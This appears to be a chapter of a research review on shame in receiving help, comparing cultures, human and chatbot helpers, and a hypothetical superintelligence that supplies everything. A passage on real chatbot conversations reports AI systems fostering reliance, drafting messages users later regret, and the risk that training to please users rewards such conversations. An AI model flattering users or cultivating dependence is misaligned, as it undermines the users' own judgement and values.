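Retired people have other advantages. Most can regard their pension as a return on decades of work, and many look after grandchildren or run local clubs. Students and parents at home also live without wages, but students are preparing for something and parents are plainly needed. These examples show that people can respect themselves without a paid job, but not that they can do so without ever having been useful.

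### When no one's work is needed

All these people lived in societies that ran on human work. The lottery winners could go back to their jobs, and the retired had usually worked already. Even the refugees' record sheets were, as far as they knew, of some use to the organisations that fed them. Alaska pays nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth, with little effect on employment. But the payment was only $1,606 in 2019, so Alaskans still have to earn a living.

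If no one's work were needed, the retirement evidence suggests that people might stop feeling ashamed of not having a job, at least once they stopped expecting to have one. The evidence from the camps suggests that they might still miss being valuable to their families. Nobody has observed both conditions together for a lifetime, and a trial that pays a few hundred people to stay at home cannot create them, because their neighbours will still have jobs.

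## Allowing for cultural differences in the shame of receiving help

Most of the evidence on benefits, care and unearned income comes from rich countries where people expect adults to earn a living. If that expectation is what makes aid shameful, someone designing aid for another society may face a smaller or different problem.

### Poverty and shame in seven countries

*The Experience of Poverty and Shame in Diverse Cultural Settings* (Walker, 2012) summarises interviews with about 30 poor adults in each of seven countries: Uganda, India, Pakistan, China, South Korea, Britain and Norway. The researchers chose people whom others in the same country would consider poor, so living conditions differed greatly between countries. The Ugandans were subsistence farmers, and a third of their households lacked clean water. The Norwegians were unemployed, but most lived in well-equipped flats only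 somewhat smaller than usual.

People in all seven countries nevertheless described much the same feelings. They hated being poor and often despised themselves for it. Most believed they had done their best but felt they had failed. Many kept up appearances or withdrew from other people. Some Ugandans stopped going to village meetings, where they felt humiliated.

The researchers' earlier study of films, novels and oral traditions from the same countries had suggested that there might be less shame in traditional societies, where people blame misfortune on fate. The interviews did not support this. The countries differed in what made people feel they had failed. In India, Pakistan and China, relatives had precise expectations about who should care for which elders, and people who fell short risked ostracism. In Britain and Norway, a run of unanswered job applications could do similar damage.

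Nearly everyone outside India thought public services made the shame worse. In India, the government listed households below the poverty line every five years, and those listed got access to various schemes. Large landowners had corruptly got themselves listed too, so poor villagers were proud to see their names beside the landowners'. This is an accidental example of how a benefit can lose its stigma when better-off people also receive it.

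*Poverty in Global Perspective* (Walker, Kyomuhendo and colleagues, 2013) concludes that shame accompanied poverty in every country studied, and that other people imposed it as much as poor people felt it. But the researchers were looking for shame, and 30 interviews are too few to show whether it is stronger in one country than another. The interviews are also better evidence about poverty than about aid. The Ugandan farmers lived mainly on what they grew, so most of their shame can't have come from receiving benefits.

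### Asking for help openly

The evidence for cultural differences in how people ask for help is clearer. In *Culture and Social Support*, Taylor, Sherman and colleagues (2004) asked 56 European American students and 56 Korean students what they did to relieve stress. Among the Americans, 57% mentioned talking to or being with other people, compared with 39% of the Koreans. One might have expected the Koreans to ask for help more readily, because they tend to see themselves as more closely tied to others.

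We can infer little about any one student from that difference. If we picked an American and a Korean at random, there would be a 48% chance that both or neither mentioned other people, and a 17% chance that only the Korean did.

In another study of 157 students in California, Asians and Asian Americans again reported seeking less help. They were more worried that sharing a problem would disturb the group, make them lose face or attract criticism. Once Taylor and colleagues allowed for these worries about relationships, the difference disappeared. A separate measure of wanting to be independent did not explain the difference. But the students' reasons overlapped so much that the measure of relationship worries also captured a good deal of their belief in solving problems alone. The study therefore doesn't rule out self-reliance as a cause.

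An experiment with couples, described in a later review also called *Culture and Social Support* (Kim, Sherman and Taylor, 2008), gives better evidence that people were worried about imposing. A hidden camera filmed one partner preparing a speech while the other worked on an easy or a difficult puzzle. Asian Americans asked for more help when their partner had the easy puzzle, while European Americans asked just as much in either case. Seeing that a helper has time to spare may therefore make asking easier for some people but not for others.

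### Comfort without asking

People can also draw comfort from others without telling them about a problem, for example by having dinner with friends the night before an operation. Taylor, Kim and Sherman call this implicit support. Unlike the invisible support in the studies of couples, it doesn't require anybody to do anything about the problem.

Taylor, Welch and colleagues (2007), in *Cultural Differences in the Impact of Social Support*, compared the two ways of using relationships. They told 81 students in California that they would have to do mental arithmetic and give a speech. Before starting, each student wrote about a group they were close to, wrote a letter asking someone close for advice and support, or wrote about places to see on campus. The table shows how much distress and cortisol (a stress hormone) changed during the session. The units are statistical ones, and higher numbers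 mean more stress:

| Students and measure | Wrote about a close group | Asked for help | Wrote about the campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and Asian American, distress | −0.28 | 0.63 | −0.19 |
| European American, distress | 0.12 | −0.44 | 0.16 |
| Asian and Asian American, cortisol | −0.13 | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| European American, cortisol | 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

Asian and Asian American students were more distressed after writing letters asking for help than after thinking about their group. However, thinking about their group, a form of implicit support, helped them no more than describing the campus did. The experiment therefore suggests that asking can hurt, but not that implicit support helps. European Americans seemed less distressed after asking, but that could have been due to chance. Each combination of culture and task had only about 14 students. Nobody answered the letters, so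 the experiment did not test the effect of receiving help.

Korean students' daily reports suggest that asking for help can be both useful and shameful. In a week-long study that Kim and colleagues describe, Koreans were more satisfied with life when they had been in touch with more people, whether or not they discussed the day's worst problem. They reported more regret and shame when they did discuss it. European Americans were more satisfied only when they had discussed the problem, and they reported no such shame. Kim and colleagues warn that an American manager could mistake an employee's silence for contentment.

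Some evidence conflicts with this picture. In *Social Support in Two Cultures*, Morling, Uchida and Frentrup (2015) asked about 50 students each in the United States and Japan to describe recent occasions when someone had done something for them. Americans were happiest with help they hadn't asked for, while Japanese students tended to feel more competent and closer to the helper when they had asked. These results leaned against the researchers' prediction that Americans would feel better about help they had asked for and Japanese students would feel worse about it.

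How much the students needed help may explain the Japanese result. Japanese students who had asked for help had usually needed it a good deal, and this accounted for much of the difference, although Morling and colleagues thought of this explanation only after seeing the data. The students also chose which occasions to describe, and most of the help came from friends. Taking notes for a friend who missed a lecture implies much less about the friend's ability than offering a stranger advice on a speech.

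### Small gifts and large favours

Hao Shen, Fang Wan and Robert Wyer reported in 2011 that people in Hong Kong were more likely than Canadians to refuse a small gift from a casual acquaintance. Their five experiments suggested that the Hong Kong participants thought about having to give something in return and refused the gift to avoid feeling indebted. The Canadians thought more about whether they wanted it. The difference disappeared when the gift came from a close friend.

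People from different cultures also acknowledge the burden on a helper in different ways. In *Cultural Differences Between Japan and the United States*, 152 people wrote an email asking for a favour. More of the Japanese apologised, and more of the Americans said thank you. An official could therefore mistake a polite apology for a sign of deep shame.

The Japanese word *amae* means presuming on someone's indulgence. For example, an adult might ask a close friend for an inconvenient favor that would be improper to ask of anyone else. The psychiatrist Takeo Doi made the idea famous in a 1971 book, published in English as *The Anatomy of Dependence*. According to Science News' *Beg Your Indulgence*, he traced it to the closeness that babies seek with their mothers.

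Such requests can please the person who receives them. In an experiment in Niiya's *Why people enjoy being asked for a favor*, both Japanese and American participants felt better when they imagined a friend making an *amae* request than when they imagined the friend not making one. In a later experiment, summarised in KAKEN, a database of Japanese research grants, people in both countries liked a stranger more after the stranger asked them for a favour.

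There is less evidence about the person who asks. Japanese people rated someone who sometimes presumes on others as more likeable than someone who never does, so a person who refuses all help may be liked less. One of the Japanese students in the study by Morling and colleagues persuaded a friend with another commitment to go out for Korean food. The student admitted that this was selfish but had a wonderful time.

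*Amae* is also a poor model for a benefits office. The request flatters a friend because it shows closeness, and the friend could refuse it. A claimant who asks an official for rent money is not showing affection. However, the American results suggest that people outside Japan also enjoy being asked, and the psychologist Kazuko Behrens believes that similar behaviour exists in cultures that have no single word for it.

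### Wanting to be someone's dependant

The anthropologist James Ferguson argues in *Declarations of Dependence* (2013) that many people in southern Africa seek to become the dependant of someone more powerful, which embarrasses Western visitors who think of dependence as a kind of bondage. In the nineteenth century, the region had plenty of land and few people, so leaders competed for followers. A follower had a place in society and a claim on the leader, and could often find another leader if treated badly. Later the mines competed for workers in a similar way.

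Mass unemployment ended this competition. According to Ferguson, the worst condition for a poor man now is to have nobody who needs him or takes responsibility for him, and such a man would rather have an unequal relationship than none. Ferguson therefore doubts that social policy should aim to make people independent. He suggests treating cash grants as a rightful share of a country's wealth, which its members can claim without having earned it or feeling grateful.

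His argument rests on history and fieldwork, and he did not measure anyone's self-respect. A man who looks for a patron to avoid hunger may still resent his position. Followers were not their leaders' equals, but they had a recognised place, partly because leaders needed them. A grant can give a person a claim on the state without making anyone need him.

### Fear of being a burden in Europe

Even neighbouring countries can differ a good deal. For *‘Burden to others’ as a public concern in advanced cancer*, interviewers telephoned 9,344 people in seven European countries. They asked people to imagine a serious illness such as cancer with less than a year to live, then to choose the two most worrying of nine problems. These are the approximate shares who chose being a burden to others:

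| Country or region | Being a burden in top two | Live alone |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 62% | 12% |
| Italy | 52% | 11% |
| England | 52% | 24% |
| Germany | 43% | 21% |
| Portugal | 42% | 11% |
| Flanders (Belgium) | 27% | 16% |
| Netherlands | 25% | 22% |

The lower concern among people living alone can't explain the gaps between countries, since England had the largest share of people living alone and still ranked near the top for concern.

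Some of the variation may come from the survey letting people choose only two problems. A Dutch person who was more afraid of suffocating had less room to mention being a burden, and breathlessness ranked second in both the Netherlands and Flanders. Those were also the only two places in the survey where euthanasia was legal at the time, which may have affected how people imagined their last year. Only 21% of the households contacted took part. Most respondents were healthy, and dying patients might answer differently.

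### Reciprocity, self-reliance and institutions

Reciprocity explains the Hong Kong refusals well, because the difference disappeared between close friends, who do not keep a strict account of favours. It also fits Walker's finding that poor people who got help from relatives felt pressure to return it. But people everywhere seem to care about repayment. In the gambling game, American, Swedish and Japanese players all tended to prefer a donor who asked for an equal return. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology distinguishes the modern Western gift, which carries no obligation, from gifts that bind people together through debt, but adds that the difference lies more in how people talk than in what they do. Cultures probably differ mostly in which helpers people feel they must repay.

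Valuing self-reliance explains less of this shame than it first appears to. European Americans were the least reluctant to seek help, when they should have been the most reluctant if an ideal of independence were the main obstacle. Ferguson's account and *amae* also suggest that depending on someone need not be shameful. Yet Ugandan farmers were ashamed of their poverty, as Norwegians were. A more general explanation is that people feel ashamed when they can't do what those around them expect, whether that means holding a job or paying for a daughter's wedding.

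Welfare institutions may affect what people expect. The political scientist Christian Albrekt Larsen argued in 2008 that the public judges poor people more harshly in countries that reserve benefits for them. The European figures also partly fit an institutional explanation. The Netherlands and Flanders had public insurance for long-term care, while Spaniards and Italians relied heavily on their families and the English had to pass a means test for social care. But Portuguese people also relied on their families and were no more worried than Germans, who had care insurance. This is only weak evidence, because the comparison covers seven places that differ in many other ways. Walker's interviewees in Norway felt shame despite the country's generous welfare state, although they were on social assistance or an activation programme rather than benefits that everyone receives.

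I find the institutional explanation the most useful of the three, although the evidence for it is thin, because it is the only one a government can act on directly. The Indian list shows that changing who receives a benefit can make it respectable even where poverty remains shameful.

### What to change from place to place

A designer should adapt how people get help, and how they can respond to it, to the local culture. Where asking is embarrassing, staff can make the first offer or visit regularly for other reasons, so that a client can mention a problem without making a special appointment. Where people feel they must return favours, a home-care agency should be reluctant to forbid its carers to accept small gifts, such as a bag of oranges. The wording should vary too. The message about helping one's community that reduced stigma in Nairobi might sound like an added obligation to someone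 whose relatives already expect too much.

Recipients everywhere should get privacy, courtesy and a clear explanation of who qualifies. Walker's interviewees and the displaced people who complained about queues came from very different societies, but both objected to officials who exposed or belittled them. People also need a way to refuse help or complain about it, especially where they are unlikely to speak up unprompted.

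A client's nationality is a poor guide to what they want. A service in Los Angeles that assumed its Korean clients would rather not discuss their problems would be wrong about many of them. The service could instead ask each new client whether staff should call regularly, wait to hear from them or go through a relative. It could ask again after a few months, when the client knows the staff better and may answer differently.

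## Choosing between a human and a machine helper

Some people would rather not tell staff about a problem, even staff they know well. A man who has gambled away his rent may find it easier to type this into a chatbot than to say it to a caseworker. Anyone designing a scheme now has to decide which kinds of help should come from a machine.

The sociologist Erving Goffman used the word "face" for the favourable image that people claim in front of others. Asking for help puts face at risk because it shows someone else that the asker can't manage alone. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on asking colleagues for help and describes the risk of looking less competent as a central drawback. It cites an early study in which employees asked sooner when they could do so more anonymously.

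A machine might prevent this loss of face. People don't usually expect a chatbot to look down on them, they owe it no favour, and using it takes up nobody's evening. But face depends only on what others think, and the gambler could still be ashamed in private. In the American survey of welfare stigma, private shame was the better predictor of poor people's unwillingness to apply. A machine may therefore help less with private shame, which is the kind that matters most to self-respect.

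### Why people turn to a machine

Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes three experiments by Eric So of the MIT Sloan School of Management and two colleagues. In one, 965 people imagined having a problem such as a large credit card debt. The cause was either something beyond their control, such as medical bills, or something embarrassing, such as frivolous spending. Most people wanted to explain the problem to a human unless the cause was embarrassing.

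Another experiment, with 744 people, also varied how competent the advisers seemed. People chose the AI if the problem was embarrassing enough, such as being caught overstating their qualifications, or if the AI seemed skilled enough. People therefore usually prefer humans partly because they believe humans give better advice, and this preference may weaken as AI improves.

In the third experiment, people described a real embarrassing problem of their own, and earned more if they disclosed more. They tried to justify their behaviour 33% of the time when writing to a human and 15% when writing to an AI. This is the most relevant result for a benefits office, where claimants often feel they have to defend themselves. According to So, the advantage disappears if people think a human will later read what they wrote. An office that passes transcripts to caseworkers should therefore expect less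 candour.

Many people also choose AI to avoid burdening someone else. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. The most common reason for choosing AI over a person was not wanting to burden or worry anyone (62.4%), and 17.8% called this their most important reason. About half as many (30.7%) said that professional help was unaffordable.

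Many of these people had other help. Only 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, and 71.3% were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. One participant expected to have to be useful to people in return for their emotional support. Seriously ill patients who feel like a burden to their families describe a similar worry.

Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, found the same motives among 53 people who had used a chatbot in a mental health crisis. A third had feared that humans would judge them, and 26% had not wanted to be a burden. The fear of judgement could be realistic, as one respondent lived in a homophobic area and had not come out to family or friends. Afterwards, 60% took a constructive step, including 38% who talked to a friend or relative or sought professional care, so for them the chatbot did not replace human help.

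Both surveys included only people who had turned to AI, so they can't show how many others would prefer a human. People who got very poor help from a chatbot may also have been less likely to take part.

*From Content to Strategy* (Wan and Hwang, 2026) reports what 26 young adults, most of them Chinese, said about asking AI for relationship advice. One man said he felt embarrassed when he asked other people, "like I owe them a favor", but not when he asked AI. His answer fits Gao and colleagues' account of indebtedness better than Greenberg's, in which help creates a debt even when the helper gives up nothing to provide it. But he may simply not think a person can owe software anything.

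People also seem to find it easier to ask a physical machine for help than a person. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025), participants sometimes struggled with a task for more than three minutes before asking a person. Twenty said they would be comfortable asking a robot, and eight said the same about a human.

However, shame may not affect how much people use a machine. Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier*, studied 395 users of Ash, an emotional-support chatbot. Users who said that shame or stigma had made ordinary therapy difficult rated Ash 0.45 points more helpful on a five-point scale than other users did, but they did not use it more. Users who mentioned the cost of therapy had 70% more sessions than those who did not. Two of the four researchers work for Ash's maker, which has an interest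 in high ratings.

### Help that nobody asked for

A machine can also offer help before anyone asks. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, had 761 American workers imagine preparing a presentation for a client. They received help from either ChatGPT or a colleague, and either asked for it or got an unexpected message offering it. They then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". Higher averages mean that the help was more threatening:

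| Helper | Worker asked for help | Worker did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 |

Workers found help more threatening when they hadn't asked for it, whether it came from ChatGPT or a colleague, as the threat-to-self-esteem model would suggest. The difference between the two helpers could have been due to chance when the help was unrequested, but requested help was about 0.4 SD more threatening from ChatGPT than from the colleague.

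That result is surprising if machines spare people embarrassment. Harari and Amir suggest that asking a colleague feels normal because colleagues expect to help one another, and that this expectation doesn't extend to AI. Some workers may also have worried that a machine could do their job. Asking a colleague for ideas isn't very embarrassing, and a machine may be easier to ask mainly when the request is embarrassing, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict So's experiments.

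In a second experiment, with 571 workers, an AI add-on either offered help and waited for an answer or produced a draft presentation without asking. Workers found the offer about as threatening as the finished draft (2.93 and 2.84), and both more threatening than help they had requested (2.47). A carer who asks "Shall I do this, or will you?" might also imply doubt about the person's ability, although the person can say no. Harari and Amir suggest letting users decide in advance how much initiative a system may take.

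The average scores were low in every group, and nobody received real help. But Harari and Amir also cite a 2024 study by Diebel and colleagues in which unrequested AI support reduced people's confidence in their own competence, particularly when the AI showed a lot of knowledge. If that is right, unrequested help could be harder to accept from a more capable machine.

### Machines with faces, and users who hide them

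People may find it harder to ask a machine for help if it looks human. The Association for Psychological Science's *Will I Look Dumb?* describes two experiments by Daeun Park, Sara Kim and Ke Zhang, in which people solved word puzzles that supposedly measured intelligence. In the first, 187 people automatically received hints from a computer icon. Only those who believed that intelligence is fixed felt more embarrassed if the icon had a face and a speech bubble.

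In the second experiment, 171 students read invented science articles claiming either that intelligence is fixed or that it can change, and then chose whether to take hints. Students who had read that intelligence is fixed took fewer hints from the humanlike icon than from the plain one, and got more answers wrong. The icon was much less humanlike than a modern chatbot, yet many chatbot users say they feel free from judgement. The puzzles may have mattered as much as the icon's face, because people thought they were taking an intelligence test.

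Relying on AI can also become a new thing to hide. One person who had used a chatbot in a crisis told Ajmani and colleagues that it was "too embarrassing" to admit. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), a study of 19 computing students, some closed the chatbot's tab or dimmed the screen when others were near. Employees in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) also hid their use of AI because they feared being judged. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) reports that people can be proud of the result and still hide how they got it. One respondent said, "Not that I'm not proud, but there is a stigma."

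The fear has some basis. Chow and colleagues cite research by the software company Atlassian in which employees were less willing to recommend a colleague who admitted using AI, even though the work was equally good. But this stigma may not last. The computing students were more open about using AI when people around them used it openly, just as food-stamp recipients were more open where many neighbours also claimed them.

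### Effort and confidence afterwards

A person may find a machine easy to ask and still be worse off later. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. One group solved problems with an AI model, GPT-5, available in a sidebar, and another group worked without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so people who skipped a problem had chosen not to try. The table shows how the two groups did on the last three problems:

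| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the early problems, but weak students in the AI group could pass by copying answers. This rule removed 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it. The second experiment screened people using a test that everyone took unaided. The drop in problem solving shrank from 0.45 to 0.20 SD, and the difference in skipping problems could have been due to chance.

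How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%, while people who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%. The hint users did about as well as people who never had AI. People chose how to use the AI, so the answers may not have caused the difference, although both groups had similar scores beforehand. The pattern resembles that of the children who gave up sooner after an adult solved their puzzle. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial in which practising mathematics with GPT-4 made school pupils worse at doing mathematics unaided, but a version designed to tutor them did less harm.

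These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the researchers tested people immediately afterward. Some participants may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing a useful tool. Nobody knows whether the effect builds up over years of use or wears off by the next day.

The evidence on confidence is mixed and comes mostly from what users say. Most of the people Wan and Hwang interviewed thought AI had improved how they communicated or given them courage to express themselves. One woman sounded like a good communicator with AI's help, but asked, "is that really me?" People who thought AI had improved their relationships tended to use it less over time, partly because they had learned to manage without it. This independence is the goal of Nadler's autonomy-oriented help, but people who want to think well of themselves may overestimate how much they have learned.

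Colleagues can also lose out when someone gets help from a machine. Chow and colleagues asked 248 office workers to imagine various tasks. The workers were less inclined to seek a colleague's help if they had used AI, particularly for brainstorming, though the effect was weaker when colleagues could see the AI conversation. The research on *amae* found that people often enjoy being asked for a favour, so when a machine spares a worker from owing one, it may also deprive a colleague of the chance to be useful. If Stark is right about self-respect, that loss could matter more than the embarrassment the machine prevents.

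### Reliance in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Anthropic employs two of the four researchers. The team looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

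Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. Some users repeatedly asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner and apparently sent them unchanged. Others later regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

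The researchers found clear signs that someone had acted against their own values in only 0.018% of conversations. The true figure is probably higher, because people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot. The accuracy of the ratings is also uncertain, since Claude made them. They were within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test when there are only four levels.

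On this account, not all reliance is harmful. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has satellite navigation has lost a skill, but she can still go where she wants. Sharma and colleagues are more concerned about people who hand over decisions that express what they care about. That is a reasonable place to draw the line for self-respect, because a person can hardly take pride in pursuing aims that come from a machine.

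Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. It says that if a person depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude should also encourage other sources of support. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. Endorsement on reflection is a sensible standard, but people who have relied on a machine for years may endorse that reliance because they have never found out what they could do alone.

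Companies also have reasons to depart from these principles. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to the conversations that Sharma and colleagues considered risky, so a company that trains its AI to please users could make the problem worse. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people relied more on chatbots that acted like a human therapist, promised confidentiality or encouraged them to keep talking. People whose chatbot had suggested talking to a friend or relative were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted. These are only correlations, but companies could test the effects of these specific behaviours.

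### A helper that users can close

Today's chatbots resemble an all-providing machine in some ways. They are available at any hour without keeping a carer awake, and they can draw on more knowledge than the person they help has. But people can close a chatbot, try another company's or ask a friend, and they still get their food, housing and bodily care elsewhere.

People may feel comfortable talking to a chatbot partly because it has little power over them. In a survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21.3% of respondents had been afraid of what might happen if they told a professional about their problem. One feared being admitted to hospital because nobody else could look after her husband, who had Alzheimer's disease. A chatbot that only talks can't admit anyone to hospital. If it also decided where people lived and what care they got, they might have good reason to hide things from it,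 even if it never seemed to judge them.

The lack of indebtedness may not carry over either, since people who feel no debt for advice about a girlfriend could still feel one for a home and a lifetime's food. The experiments on persistence are also an imperfect guide, because they measured what people did once the AI was gone. People with a permanent provider might never have to find out what they could no longer do.

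Sharma and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a bad conversation and a society in which AI has pushed people out of the economy and culture. Someone who regrets sending a message that a chatbot wrote can apologise and write the next one herself. People pushed out of the economy and culture would have fewer ways to act on their values, even if every conversation they had with AI were good.

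## Applying the evidence to a superintelligence that provides everything

People who use chatbots today still have to find their own rent, food and care. Suppose instead that a superintelligence supplies everyone with all they need, for life. Nobody lives on wages, so nobody has self-supporting neighbours. The superintelligence gives up nothing by helping, and people can't repay it because they have nothing it needs. It does every task better than any human. It may also govern, or it may carry out the decisions of an elected government.

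Nobody has studied people who depend on a superintelligence for everything. The claimants, patients and refugees in the research lived in a world that depended on human work, helping them usually took other people's money or effort, and the studies were short compared with a lifetime. Some of these differences should make dependence easier to bear and others harder, so a designer has to consider separately how each finding applies.

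### Bostrom, Danaher and Yudkowsky

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses almost exactly this case in his book *Deep Utopia*. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom separates two problems. The first is the loss of jobs, or "shallow redundancy", which he thinks a culture that taught people to enjoy art, sport and conversation could solve. The second, "deep redundancy", is worse because people would no longer have a practical reason even to exercise if tiny machines could condition their muscles while they slept.

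Bostrom is still fairly optimistic. He suggests that an AI could give people what he calls artificial purpose by designing absorbing challenges for them. He also thinks people might find meaning in loving and appreciating what is good, without producing any of it. These replies fit Rawls's account of self-respect better than Stark's. A woman who climbs Everest on foot has an aim she thinks worth pursuing, even though a machine could carry her to the top. But her climb gives nothing to anyone else, and Stark thinks self-respect depends on having something to offer.

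In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a way around this. One person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb would benefit the person who made the pledge. Alexander finds this a little gimmicky and suggests playing in a match your community cares about as a more natural version.

In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, the legal scholar John Danaher worries more about passivity. He argues that automation could turn people from moral agents, who take responsibility for what they do, into moral patients, who mostly have good things done for them. He expects algorithms to take over much of politics and private life too, leaving people without jobs fewer other places to put their energy. He calls basic income partly "agency-denying" because recipients are given an income instead of earning it by producing something.

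Disabled people who direct their own assistants are a counterexample to part of this argument, since they receive a lot of help without being passive. Danaher has also written more hopefully about automation. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that work is bad for most people and that they could flourish in virtual worlds instead. In *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence* (2020), he finds fears of human obsolescence less compelling than they first appear.

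In *Amputation of Destiny*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent Minds supply people with everything. The one desire that the Culture can't satisfy from within is "the urge not to feel useless", so it does good works among other civilisations. Yudkowsky objects that the Minds could do this work better and faster than the humans. The Minds don't need the humans, he writes, "and yet the humans need to be needed". He would either keep superintelligences out of the activities that people build their lives around, or create people who don't mind being overshadowed.

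Yudkowsky also warns against helping people too much. In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), he argues that having a way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to someone who refuses to use it. He prefers stable rules that are the same for everyone to a provider that keeps adjusting individual lives. All three writers identify dangers that a designer should take seriously, but they rely on philosophical argument and fiction, and none measured how recipients feel.

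### Universal high income

Company leaders now publicly promise something like this future. Stanciuc (2026), in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*, reports that Elon Musk told journalists at the White House in September 2026 to expect an "age of abundance" in which everyone would receive a universal high income and could have better medical care than he has now. A reporter objected that this would not be true for people without jobs.

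*Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. OpenAI's Sam Altman no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough, and wants citizens to own a stake in the wealth AI creates.

In *Basic Income Is Posthumanist*, Bryson (2025) suspects that some technologists favour basic income because they think what most people do has no value. She adds that whoever pays the income can stop, whereas having other people depend on you is a form of security.

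Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report that 64% of American adults think AI will undermine "our sense of purpose" by replacing people in most tasks, while 36% think it will help people find greater purpose. Respondents may have been more pessimistic about other people than about themselves. In another poll, of just over 2,000 Americans, respondents did not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia attractive (Teslo, 2026, *Building an unpopular world*).

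Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most workers said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but 20% said they would stay even if offered 120% of it. Only 26% valued their jobs mainly for the pay and benefits.

These workers were imagining leaving jobs that still needed doing. A nurse who would turn down 120% of her salary to leave because her patients need her would lose that reason for staying if a machine nursed them better. The survey measured what people value in work now, so it can't show how they would feel after ten years in which nobody needed them to work.

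### What the findings predict

No town yet lives entirely on a superintelligence, but researchers could test most of these predictions in places where machines supply a large part of what people need:

| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| When everyone receives, people stop feeling ashamed in front of their neighbours | Fairly high | People still hide what they receive |
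| Private shame lasts among people who grew up expecting to earn a living | Moderate | They are no more ashamed than people who grew up expecting not to |
| Help threatens self-esteem mainly in people who compare themselves with the provider | Low | People who never make the comparison lose just as much self-esteem |
| Frail people feel much less guilt about exhausting their carers | High | People with machine carers feel as guilty as people with human ones |
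| People accept full solutions calmly, but some lose self-respect anyway | Moderate for the calm, low for the loss | Calm recipients feel as equal to others, and pursue their own aims as much, as people who do more for themselves |
| A good income does not make up for not being needed | Moderate | People with no useful role feel as valuable to their families as people with one |

The first prediction extends a pattern researchers have seen. Food-stamp recipients were slightly more open about the benefit where more of their neighbours received it, and unemployment hurt British people less where it was common.

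People can feel ashamed when no one is watching, so their shame could outlast other people's contempt. But unemployed Germans became more satisfied with life when they retired, which suggests that the shame lasts only as long as people believe they ought to be earning. Children who never expected to earn a living may not feel it at all.

The early experiments on donors give conflicting predictions for a superintelligence. Aid from someone dissimilar raised recipients' self-esteem, while aid from a rich player lowered it, and a superintelligence would be both very unlike its recipients and far richer than they are. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether recipients compare themselves with the provider. Few people think less of themselves because a crane can lift more than they can, but they are more likely to compare themselves with a provider that talks like a person. The larger modern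 studies of gifts found only small effects on recipients' feelings, so it is uncertain even whether aid from a superintelligence would raise or lower self-esteem.

People would probably feel less guilt about burdening a carer, because a machine doesn't give up a job or lose sleep to look after them. Many people already turn to AI for emotional support partly to avoid burdening anyone. It is much less clear whether people would feel indebted, because Greenberg's theory and Gao and colleagues' theory differ on help that requires no sacrifice from the helper. If Greenberg is right, people would feel indebted for everything they had and could never repay the debt.

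Nadler's model implies that most people would probably accept a superintelligence's solutions without resentment, though they might still feel inferior, because its lead over humans would be permanent and few would think it unjust.

Equal standing is a relation between people, so there is some reason to hope that it would survive: a machine that outperforms everyone doesn't lower anyone's rank among humans. But if a few people controlled the machine, everyone else would depend on them, and Nadler's results would apply much more directly.

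The prediction about being needed rests mainly on the work-and-cash experiment in the refugee camps in Bangladesh. But the families in that experiment were poor, and a family that already has everything gains nothing from another wage. So even if people kept doing paid work under a superintelligence, it might not make them feel valuable in the same way.

### The same goods under two designs

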